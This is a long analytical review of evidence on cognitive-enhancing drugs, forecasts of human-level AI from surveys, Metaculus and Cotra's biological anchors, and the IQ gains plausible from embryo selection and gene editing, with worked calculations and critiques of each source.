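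Modafinil had a significant effect on only one of eight abilities, memory updating, which means replacing old items held in mind with new ones. With eight comparisons, one may well look significant by chance, and this result rests on five studies and is sensitive to which of them the analysis includes. Methylphenidate did better. Besides recall, it improved sustained attention by 0.42 SD and the ability to hold back an automatic response by 0.27 SD.

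Roberts and colleagues' conclusion that d-amphetamine produces no improvement is too strong. Its average effect was as large as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much across the ten studies that the true effect could be zero or nearly half a standard deviation. The positive results, however, may be too high, because the team could not get usable data from 22 published papers, many of which had found no effect.

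Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) combined 19 trials of single doses, a few of them in psychiatric patients, and found an average gain of 0.10 SD (0.05 to 0.15), with no significant difference between 100 and 200 milligrams. An earlier review of methylphenidate and amphetamine, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), covered 48 studies and 1,409 people. It found a medium-sized effect on memory after a delay, but also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. It concluded that the overall benefit was modest.

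### Why 0.1 SD is not 1.5 IQ points

An effect of 0.1 SD is very small. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. If one typical volunteer took modafinil and another took a placebo, the one on modafinil would score higher about 53% of the time.

A gain of 0.1 SD in these studies doesn't show that modafinil adds 1.5 points of IQ, even though one SD on an IQ test is 15 points. The SD in these studies is the spread of scores on one laboratory task among volunteers, who are mostly in their twenties and often students. They probably differ from one another less than the whole population does, and dividing by a smaller spread makes the same gain look larger.

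The conversion can also understate a drug's effect. Suppose a drug raises scores on each of ten tests by 0.1 SD, and the tests correlate with one another at 0.3. The total score then rises by about 0.16 SD, because the drug's small effects add up while a person's good and bad results on separate tests partly cancel out. That would be two or three IQ points for somebody who took all ten tests while on the drug.

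Even then, the person would lose the points when the drug wore off, and these single-dose trials did not test for lasting improvement. Part of the gain may come from being more awake or more willing to persist with a dull task. Critics and defenders of drug research disagree about whether the effects are small because of the brain's evolved limits or because of weak incentives to develop enhancers.

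### When the task is harder

Laboratory tests of memory and attention are much simpler than most skilled work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 a more demanding task, the knapsack problem. Participants had up to four minutes to choose, from 10 or 12 items with different weights and values, the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. Picking the items with the best ratio of value to weight often fails to find that combination, so people have to search methodically. Each participant attended four sessions at least a week apart and received a different treatment at each, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of d-amphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which treatment was being given.

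People on methylphenidate, d-amphetamine or modafinil tried harder and did slightly worse than on placebo. They found the best combination of items for the knapsack about half the time, which was not significantly different from placebo, but the average value of their solutions fell a little. On methylphenidate, they took around 50% longer, according to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*, and moved about six more items in and out of the knapsack. On d-amphetamine, they made seven extra moves. On modafinil, the increases in time and moves were too small to be significant on their own.

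The quality of effort, which Bowman and colleagues measured as the value gained per move, fell on all three drugs. The drop was as large as they would expect from making the problem considerably harder. Participants' first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly. People who were above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who were below average tended to rise above it. This reversal comes from only one trial, of 40 people who took fairly high doses and had no experience with the drugs. The researchers could not predict from standard cognitive tests who would get worse.

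A Stanford trial of a practical task had a more encouraging result. Pilots took 5 milligrams of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil for a month and then flew a simulated Cessna. Laurance's *Messing with our minds* reports that they did better than pilots on placebo, especially in emergencies. But donepezil can cause dizziness, fainting and vomiting, which are serious drawbacks for a pilot.

### Trials of 2025 and 2026

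The most realistic recent trial tested whether methylphenidate improves students' exam grades. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students four short texts to learn and an exam the next day. One group took 20 milligrams before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant.

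That result is less decisive than the title suggests. The gap between 7.0 and 6.4 is about 0.4 SD, as large as the best effects in the 2020 review. A trial with about 25 students per group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 SD or larger. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group. Small samples also help explain why trials of these drugs so often disagree. In another small trial, which Setionago (2025) describes in *Study*, 25 adults made fewer errors on a numerical memory task after 10 milligrams of methylphenidate but did no better on the other tests.

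Some of the newest trials in healthy people test plant extracts. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cistanche tubulosa-Ginkgo biloba combination enhances memory via cortico-cerebellar reorganization*, report better memory in a 30-day trial with 117 participants, and two of the institutions involved belong to the supplement company Amway. *Influence of a full-spectrum aqueous extract of black cardamom*, a 2026 trial with 24 people in each group, reports gains in attention and processing speed over 14 days. Both trials lasted longer than the usual single-dose study, but their results are weak evidence until independent researchers replicate them.

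Research on newer types of drug has mostly left open whether they help healthy people. *Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, a 2025 review, lists trials of compounds that act on several signalling systems in the brain, some with promising results. All of the trials were in patients with schizophrenia, which impairs thinking, so even a clear success would not show how much healthy people would gain. None of this work gives a reason to raise the estimates from 2019 and 2020.

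Demand has grown anyway. *Beyond attention*, a 2026 paper, cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5% in 2015.

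## Surveys, prediction sites and computing-power models, 2009 to 2024

In 2009, a small Californian group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched The Uncertain Future, a website that let visitors enter their beliefs about computing, brains, wars and human enhancement, and calculated the chance that human-level AI would exist by each year. Forecasters have since replaced most of the dates from the website and from the surveys and models that followed it up to 2024, usually with earlier ones, but they still use the methods.

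Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, introduced the site as an alternative to futurists who tell a single story. They noted that Kurzweil had published a whole timeline without probabilities. Visitors answered separate questions, such as how long computer chips would keep improving, how much computation a brain performs and how likely a nuclear war was. They gave each answer as a probability curve, and the site showed experts' opinions beside it for visitors who had none of their own. Many visitors found that the future they thought most likely had a probability below 50% by their own estimates.

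### Enhancement as faster research

The Uncertain Future's *Question 9* asked about human enhancement, and mentioned embryo selection, drugs, brain-training games and brain-computer interfaces. In the model, these made scientists more productive rather than producing a superintelligence directly. AI therefore came sooner, "as though time were running faster", according to the site's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*. In an example from the site's technical notes, *A9 Math*, AI would otherwise arrive in 2060, but smarter scientists have done ten extra years' worth of work by 2050, so it arrives then.

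The unit of progress was the research year, the amount that 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a year. For each calendar year, the model calculated how many research years went by:

1. It counted the people whose parents had used iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique for running several generations of selection in the laboratory. They started work at 20, and each counted as several ordinary researchers. The user chose how many.
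2. It added these to the 100,000 ordinary researchers.
3. It multiplied the total by a factor for every other kind of enhancement, including drugs. This factor was 1 in 2010 and moved gradually to the user's own estimate for 2070.
4. It divided the result by 100,000.

Two hypothetical users, who both expect AI in 2060 without enhancement, illustrate how the routes differ. The first thinks drugs and devices will make every researcher 20% more productive by 2070, with the gain building up from 2010. AI then arrives in mid-2056. The second expects no help from drugs, but 1,000 selected children a year from 2030, each of whom will eventually do the work of ten ordinary scientists. None of these children does research until 2050, and AI arrives in 2057. So a weak enhancement that reaches every scientist can bring AI forward slightly more than a very strong one whose recipients need twenty years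 to grow up. The comparison depends on the 20% figure, however, and the drug trials of the period measured memory and attention rather than scientific output.

The model probably exaggerated both effects. It treated a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, although some experiments take time no matter how many people are available. It also assumed that the selected scientists would add to the existing workforce instead of taking other people's jobs.

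### The expert surveys

The expert surveys that followed covered machines but not enhancement. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited AI researchers. They asked each group when a machine would be able to work in most professions "at least as well as a typical human". About 170 people replied, 31% of those invited. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined medians as 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

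About two thirds of the replies came from participants at the conferences, who were unusually interested in the question. The 50% date was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the Greek researchers, only a tenth of whom replied.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, then began a series of larger surveys. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, thought this sample was a fairly good cross-section of the field, without the earlier poll's excess of people from "weird futurist conferences". AI Impacts also defined "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked separately about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

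| Survey | Replies | Milestone | 50% date | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | about 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Same | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Same | 2047 | 2116 |

The move from 2040 to 2061 comes partly from the harder milestone and partly from the way AI Impacts put the question, so it does not mean that researchers lost confidence. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2057 for the participants who answered the question in the form used in the earlier poll. AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

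In 2019 another team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. A year later OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that convinced many people that simply making models larger would work. The progress that followed the survey led researchers to move their dates earlier.

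AI researchers' forecast date for machines doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also covers narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of only one year, and for 11 of them it moved later.

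### 2047 or 2116

The 2023 survey's dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, which makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do all or nearly all occupations too. No participant had to reconcile the two dates, because AI Impacts randomly chose different people for each question, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

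Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well have led them to choose later dates.

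A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the participants gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success after 10, 20 and 50 years, and the researchers worked out the 50% date from their answers. For machines doing every task, the first group's date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

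Most of the AI researchers surveyed probably had no settled date in mind and made one up when asked, which would explain why the wording had such a large effect. The survey therefore does not show that they believe in 2047 or 2116. With 2,778 replies, AI Impacts could measure the average answer to each question very precisely, but a larger sample does not reconcile the different answers to nearly identical questions. Changes between rounds are more informative because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is better evidence that researchers changed their minds than either date is of when the machines will arrive.

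The analysts' choices add further uncertainty. Each participant gave only three points on a curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to decide what curve to draw through those points and how to combine the curves of people who disagree.

In the survey's one question close to superintelligence, respondents estimated how likely AI was to be "vastly better than humans" at all professions two years and thirty years after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Counting from 2047, superintelligence would become more likely than not in the 2070s, although combining medians this way gives only a rough estimate.

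Critics often complain that few people answered the surveys. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that this is normal for such a large survey, that the invitation did not reveal the topic in any detail, and that many participants received $50. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. This bias is small compared with the 69-year gap between forecasts under two different wordings.

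AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of experts that began in 2025 and periodically answers new questions.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's idea of using the brain to forecast when AI would arrive. Moravec had asked when computers would run as fast as a brain, whereas Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated when somebody could afford to train a system as capable as one. The forecast was for "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

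The model starts with the computation needed to run the system. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and allowed the AI ten times as many, because its design might be less efficient than the brain's. The next step, estimating the computation needed to train the system, is much harder. Cotra used six comparisons, the "anchors" of the title, and gave each a weight.

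| Anchor | Basis for the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
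| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The estimates range from 10^24 operations, which a brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs in about thirty years, to 10^41, Cotra's figure for evolution.

In the model's short-horizon anchor, for example, a brain-sized network has about 3 × 10^14 adjustable numbers and, by Cotra's scaling rule, needs about 6 × 10^14 examples to learn from. If it spends 30 seconds on each example, at 10^16 operations a second, training takes about 2 × 10^32 operations, using rounded inputs. This is rounded to 10^32 here.

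In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so this training run would have cost $1,000 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. Three trends close the gap between the cost and the money available. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Better algorithms halve the amount needed every three years in this case. Companies also spend more. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy's output.

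| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $79 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | $6.2 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2035 | $490 billion | $32 billion |
| 2038 | $106 billion | $91 billion |

The lines cross in 2038. If training takes a thousand times more computation, as it does on the medium-horizon anchor, they cross around 2050, because the budget reaches its ceiling before then. Cotra repeated the calculation over the whole range of each anchor, weighted and combined the results, and got a median of about 2050.

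In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. One reason was that she had lowered the threshold, since AI that automated enough of scientific research might set off the transformation before it could do everything else. Another was the success of language models, which learn by predicting the next word and so get immediate feedback. Their success made the short-horizon anchor, which requires less computing power, more plausible.

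The rate of improvement in algorithms was the input that most needed changing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, rather than every two or three years. That change alone moves the date on the path above from 2038 to 2029. Their full uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months gives dates from late 2026 to 2033. Such fast progress may not last, and the estimate comes from language models rather than from anything like a brain.

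The most hostile review came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute behind The Uncertain Future. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation in one is almost no guide to the amount needed in the other, and that Moravec had already made the same mistake. That goes too far, since language models did improve fairly predictably as companies spent more on computation. But Yudkowsky was right that biology can't settle whether to use 10^24 or 10^41, so the median depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement.

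### The Metaculus date

A survey or a report stays as it was on the day of publication, while the forecast on Metaculus moves whenever somebody updates. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked the site's users for the date on which somebody would publicly announce such a system. The question requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- *Conversation.* It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio files. The judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.
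- *Robotics.* Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- *Knowledge.* On a large set of exam questions compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- *Programming.* It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

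It must also be one integrated system that can, for example, explain its answers or report on its progress with the car. Several specialised programs joined together would not count. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions is enough. The answer is the date the public first learned of the system's abilities.

These conditions do not define superintelligence or the machines that Grace and colleagues describe, which can do every task. A system could meet all four and still be poor at science, or be excellent at science and fail because it cannot build the car.

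Metaculus combines the forecasts by averaging everyone's latest probability curves, giving more weight to recent ones. It numbers the forecasters from the least recently updated to the most recent and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. The date it displays is the median of the averaged curve. With 1,800 forecasters, the 180 who updated last have almost 90% of the weight. This keeps the date current even if most people never return to the question, but the date can also move when different people submit forecasts, even if no one has changed their mind.

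*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Much of the fall came in 2022 and early 2023, as Google and OpenAI released a series of stronger language models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The fall was uneven. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 when 1,499 people had taken part, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median had moved later, to October 2033. It was September 2032 on 15 March 2026, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki.

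The forecast date depends a good deal on the criteria. A second Metaculus question, on the first "weakly general" AI, replaces the four conditions above with an easier Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In October 2025 its median was August 2027, six years earlier than the first question's. The date also depends on how a site summarizes its forecasts. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's criteria but displays the average year instead of the median. At one point it showed 2036. A long tail of late years raises the average more than the median, so the average can be later even when Manifold's traders and Metaculus's forecasters agree completely.

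## Genetic selection and editing: dates proposed from 2014 to 2026

People who expect biology to greatly raise human intelligence are usually thinking of genetics. Much of the variation in intelligence between people comes from thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. In principle, parents could have a much more intelligent child if the child inherited more of the favourable variants that people already carry.

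Most later forecasts start from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which considered parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose among their embryos by a genetic prediction of intelligence. Shulman worked on it as a research fellow at MIRI, the institute behind The Uncertain Future, and MIRI announced the preprint in *New Paper* (2013). Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years, or by 2064. Large effects would take several generations, unless scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which could allow very large changes much sooner.

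Genetically selected or edited children need time to grow up, so any who are to be 25 by 2064 must be born by 2039, halfway through the fifty-year period.

### The gain from one round of selection

To predict an embryo's IQ, a company calculates a polygenic score. Researchers first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate the effect of each variant. The score is the sum of the effects of all the variants that the embryo carries. For a couple with ten embryos, the expected gain from choosing the one with the highest score works out as follows:

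1. The highest of ten random values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean.
2. The score predicts IQ only partly. If it predicts 12% of the variance, its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35, and 1.54 SDs of score are worth 0.53 SDs of IQ.
3. Siblings differ less than strangers do. The genetic variance among them is half that of the population, so their SD is 0.71 times as large, which leaves 0.38 SDs.
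4. One SD is 15 IQ points, so the gain is about 5.7 points.

The 12% figure is for a published score that *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites. The gain is relative to an embryo the same couple picks at random. It would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 65th and, unlike the effect of a pill, should last for life.

The real gain is smaller, partly because some of a score's predictive power in the general population comes from family background. Parents who carry variants associated with doing well at school also tend to give their children a home that helps them do well. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. If the correlation is an eighth weaker among siblings, the gain falls from 5.7 points to 5.0, and if it is 40% weaker, to 3.4.

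Few couples have ten embryos to choose from, and the best embryo does not always lead to a birth. Ryan Beck, who reviewed the subject for Metaculus in the early 2020s, gives a median of five embryos per couple. With five, the gain falls from 5.7 points to 4.3. Parents will also want to select for health. When they select equally for two traits with a correlation of 0.5, the gain in each is about 87% of what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

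Having many more embryos would help surprisingly little, since the best of 1,000 is, on average, only about twice as far above the mean as the best of ten.

### How much a score could predict

The gain depends heavily on the score's accuracy, and researchers disagree about how accurate it can become. Beck reports that Shulman and Bostrom estimated an average gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos and 18.8 from a hundred. The calculation above gives the same numbers if the score predicts 50% of the variance, but no published score for IQ has come near that. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, later estimated that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in current test scores, and that parents could gain at most 9 points from ten embryos.

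*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives an even lower limit. It uses a large 2022 study of siblings, in which common variants explained only 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Even with a perfect polygenic score based on those variants, selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. The best score at the time predicted 4.9% of the variance, which gives a gain of 3.6 points.

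| Variance predicted | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Recent score, in the sibling critique | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 12% | Score used in the calculation above | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 14% | Limit from the sibling study | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 35% | Future score in one of Beck's scenarios | 7.3 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

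The 14% limit is probably too low. Large genetic studies use short tests, which measure intelligence poorly. If only 60% of the variance in test scores reflects lasting differences between people, then 14% of the variance in scores is about 23% of the variance in the underlying ability, and the best of ten embryos would gain about 8 points. Studies of common variants also miss rare ones. Twin studies, which compare identical twins with fraternal ones, attribute 60 to 80% of the variance in IQ to genes, although they may overestimate the genetic share if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike.

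Results for height suggest that larger studies might improve genetic prediction of cognitive ability. Height is about 80% heritable in twin studies, and a genetic score from a study of about five million people predicts around 40% of the variance. The largest study of cognitive ability that Beck found had about 270,000 people. That was more than three times as many as in the previous study, but the share of variance predicted by the score rose only from 4.8% to 5.2%. Progress since then has come partly from combining IQ with related measures such as years of education. For parents choosing now, a reasonable estimate of the gain is 3 to 6 IQ points from ten embryos and 3 to 4 from five.

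### What the companies claim

By 2026 parents could buy genetic predictions about their embryos. Porneso (*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, 2026) names four American start-ups that score embryos: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. Nucleus, which is backed by Peter Thiel's investment fund, says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026).

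Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes it as a gap between a couple's embryos. If that means the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents should expect a gain of half that, about 7 points, over an average embryo. Even then, the score would have to predict 19% of the variance in IQ, more than the sibling study's results support. If 14 points were instead the gain over an average embryo, the score would have to predict about 77% of the variance, nearly everything that twin studies attribute to genes.

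Nobody can check such predictions until the children are old enough for a reliable IQ test. Porneso reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that nobody had yet shown polygenic screening to be accurate, safe or useful to patients. He adds that screening suits infertile couples badly because they tend to have few embryos, and that ranking fewer than five doesn't work. That limit is too strict, since choosing between two embryos still gains about 2 IQ points with a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, but few parents would go through IVF for that.

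### Repeated selection in the laboratory

A single round of embryo selection can use only the genetic variants that happen to come together in one of a couple's embryos. Breeders of plants and animals achieve much larger changes by selecting again in every generation, which would take centuries in humans. Repeated embryo selection would carry out these generations in the laboratory. Scientists would choose the best embryo, take stem cells from it, turn them into eggs or sperm, and combine these with others to make new embryos. They would repeat these steps, and only the last embryo chosen would become a child.

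The missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2021, Japanese researchers made mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some of the resulting mice lived to adulthood. Besides its DNA, a cell carries epigenetic marks, which are chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an egg or sperm needs the right ones for an embryo to develop normally. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* names getting these marks right as the main bottleneck, and says that researchers don't fully understand which marks are needed or how to produce them.

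If they solve it, the essay predicts that such methods would choose a genome 10 SDs above average on the polygenic score. Its cautious estimate is that a third of this would become a gain in IQ, which is 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. An average couple could then have a child with an IQ of 150, as high as about one person in 2,300 reaches. That would be an enormous change, but not superintelligence. The essay's goal is people 7 SDs above average in IQ, which would take about 20 SDs of selection on the same score.

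These are extrapolations far beyond the data. Researchers calibrate the scores on living people, almost none of whom are more than 4 SDs above average on them, and nobody knows whether the variants' effects still add up at 10 SDs. Gains would also shrink if all the embryos descended from one couple, because each round would leave less variation to select from.

### Editing embryos and adult brains

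Editing could produce the same genome more directly, by changing unfavourable variants into favourable ones. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported progress with base editing, which swaps one letter of DNA for another without cutting both strands. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the team corrected harmful variants of two genes in human embryos with fairly high efficiency, but cautioned about using the method in patients.

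Raising intelligence would be much harder than correcting one gene. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 500 edits, all in the same cell and without serious damage elsewhere in the genome. Scientists would also need to know which variants to change. Polygenic scores can predict IQ without this knowledge, because people usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. A variant with no effect on IQ can therefore help predict it by sitting near one that has an effect, but editing the first variant would achieve nothing. Nearly all the variants in these scores lie in parts of the genome with no known function, as Porneso points out, and finding the ones that affect IQ is difficult.

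Researchers could get around the problem of many edits by editing stem cells, checking the results and growing an embryo only from a correctly edited cell. In theory, this could match the 50 points from repeated selection, but it faces the same epigenetic obstacle.

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. However, nobody can get an editing tool into enough of the brain's billions of cells, and the tools can damage DNA. The effect would also be weaker than in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing and adults are past the periods when learning is easiest. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts an "optimistic ceiling" at 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. It offers no experimental evidence for this figure, which seems high even as a ceiling for a treatment given after the brain has formed.

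No company has announced a product of this kind, and the companies working on embryo editing say they want to prevent disease. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, launched in 2025 with plans for gene-edited babies and soon closed, citing money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who had founded Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics in March 2026 to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. In September the company was still testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

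Business Standard (2025) reported that another company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million by late 2025, with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong among its backers. According to KQED, Preventive's founder said the company would not bring a baby to term until laboratory research had shown the method to be safe.

### Objections that could delay the dates

Safety is the most serious objection to large changes, because the scores rest on statistical patterns that researchers only partly understand. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes an example from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Variants that raised IQ in people who inherited them tended to go with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but did not pass them on. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Researchers suspected that the study's participants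 were unrepresentative, but simulating strong bias of this kind produced a correlation of only −0.26. The pattern may still be an artefact. If it isn't, a score that mixes the two effects would favour some of the wrong variants. Selecting hard for IQ might also increase the risk of some diseases, although parents could select against known risks at the same time.

This danger is small with one round of selection, because the couple could have had the same child anyway. It grows with repeated selection and with editing, which would produce genetic combinations that no parents have had before. Edits also pass to later generations, along with any mistakes.

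The child cannot consent to any of this. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* accepts this objection and replies that scientists could also give the child genes for exceptional health. That would improve the trade-off for the child, but the child still would not have consented. Adults could at least decide for themselves whether to have their own brains edited.

Inequality is already a concern with selection. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are buying a possible advantage that others cannot afford, and Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that the start-ups push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. An advantage of 3 to 6 points is small beside what wealthy parents can give a child in other ways, but an advantage of 50 points would not be. Ancestry is another source of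 inequality, because most of the studies behind the scores used people of European descent and the predictions are less accurate for everyone else.

American companies openly sell embryo selection, but US rules prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, as NPR (2025) reported. Preventive has therefore looked at other countries. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), which criticizes the plan.

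Public opinion could change faster than the law. In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply.

### Forecasts for 2050

Beck's forecast concerned a Metaculus question, whether genetic methods that raise IQ by 10 points would be commercially available by 2050. He started at 25%, then reviewed the evidence and considered three ways of getting there:

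- a score that predicts 50% of the variance, which he gave a 40% chance
- a score that predicts 35%, with at least ten embryos to choose from, at 72%
- a score that predicts 20%, with 45 embryos grown from laboratory-made eggs, at 73%

Beck lowered the highest of these slightly, to 70%, because parents would also select for other traits. He then gave a 70% chance that costs, politics and public opinion would allow the service to be sold. Multiplying the two gives 49%.

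If Beck's inputs are right, this estimate is a little too low. Any one of the three ways would be enough, so the chance that at least one succeeds is no lower than the chance of the most likely one, and probably higher. But all three need a score that predicts at least 20% of the variance. If the limit within families is 14%, a gain of 10 points takes a hundred embryos, and only laboratory-made eggs could supply that many. Metaculus users gave about a 90% chance that a child would be born from such eggs by 2050, which seems high for a method that had worked only in mice. Beck's first figure of 25% is at least as easy to defend as his final one.

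All these dates are for a birth or the sale of a service. The table adds the time until the children are 25.

| Event | Date | The children turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First known gene-edited babies, in China | 2018 | 2043 |
| Companies sell embryo selection for IQ | By 2026 | About 2052, for embryos chosen in late 2026 |
| First child from laboratory-made eggs (Metaculus users, about 90%) | By 2050 | By 2075 |
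| A 10-point gain is on sale (Beck, 49%) | By 2050 | By about 2076 |

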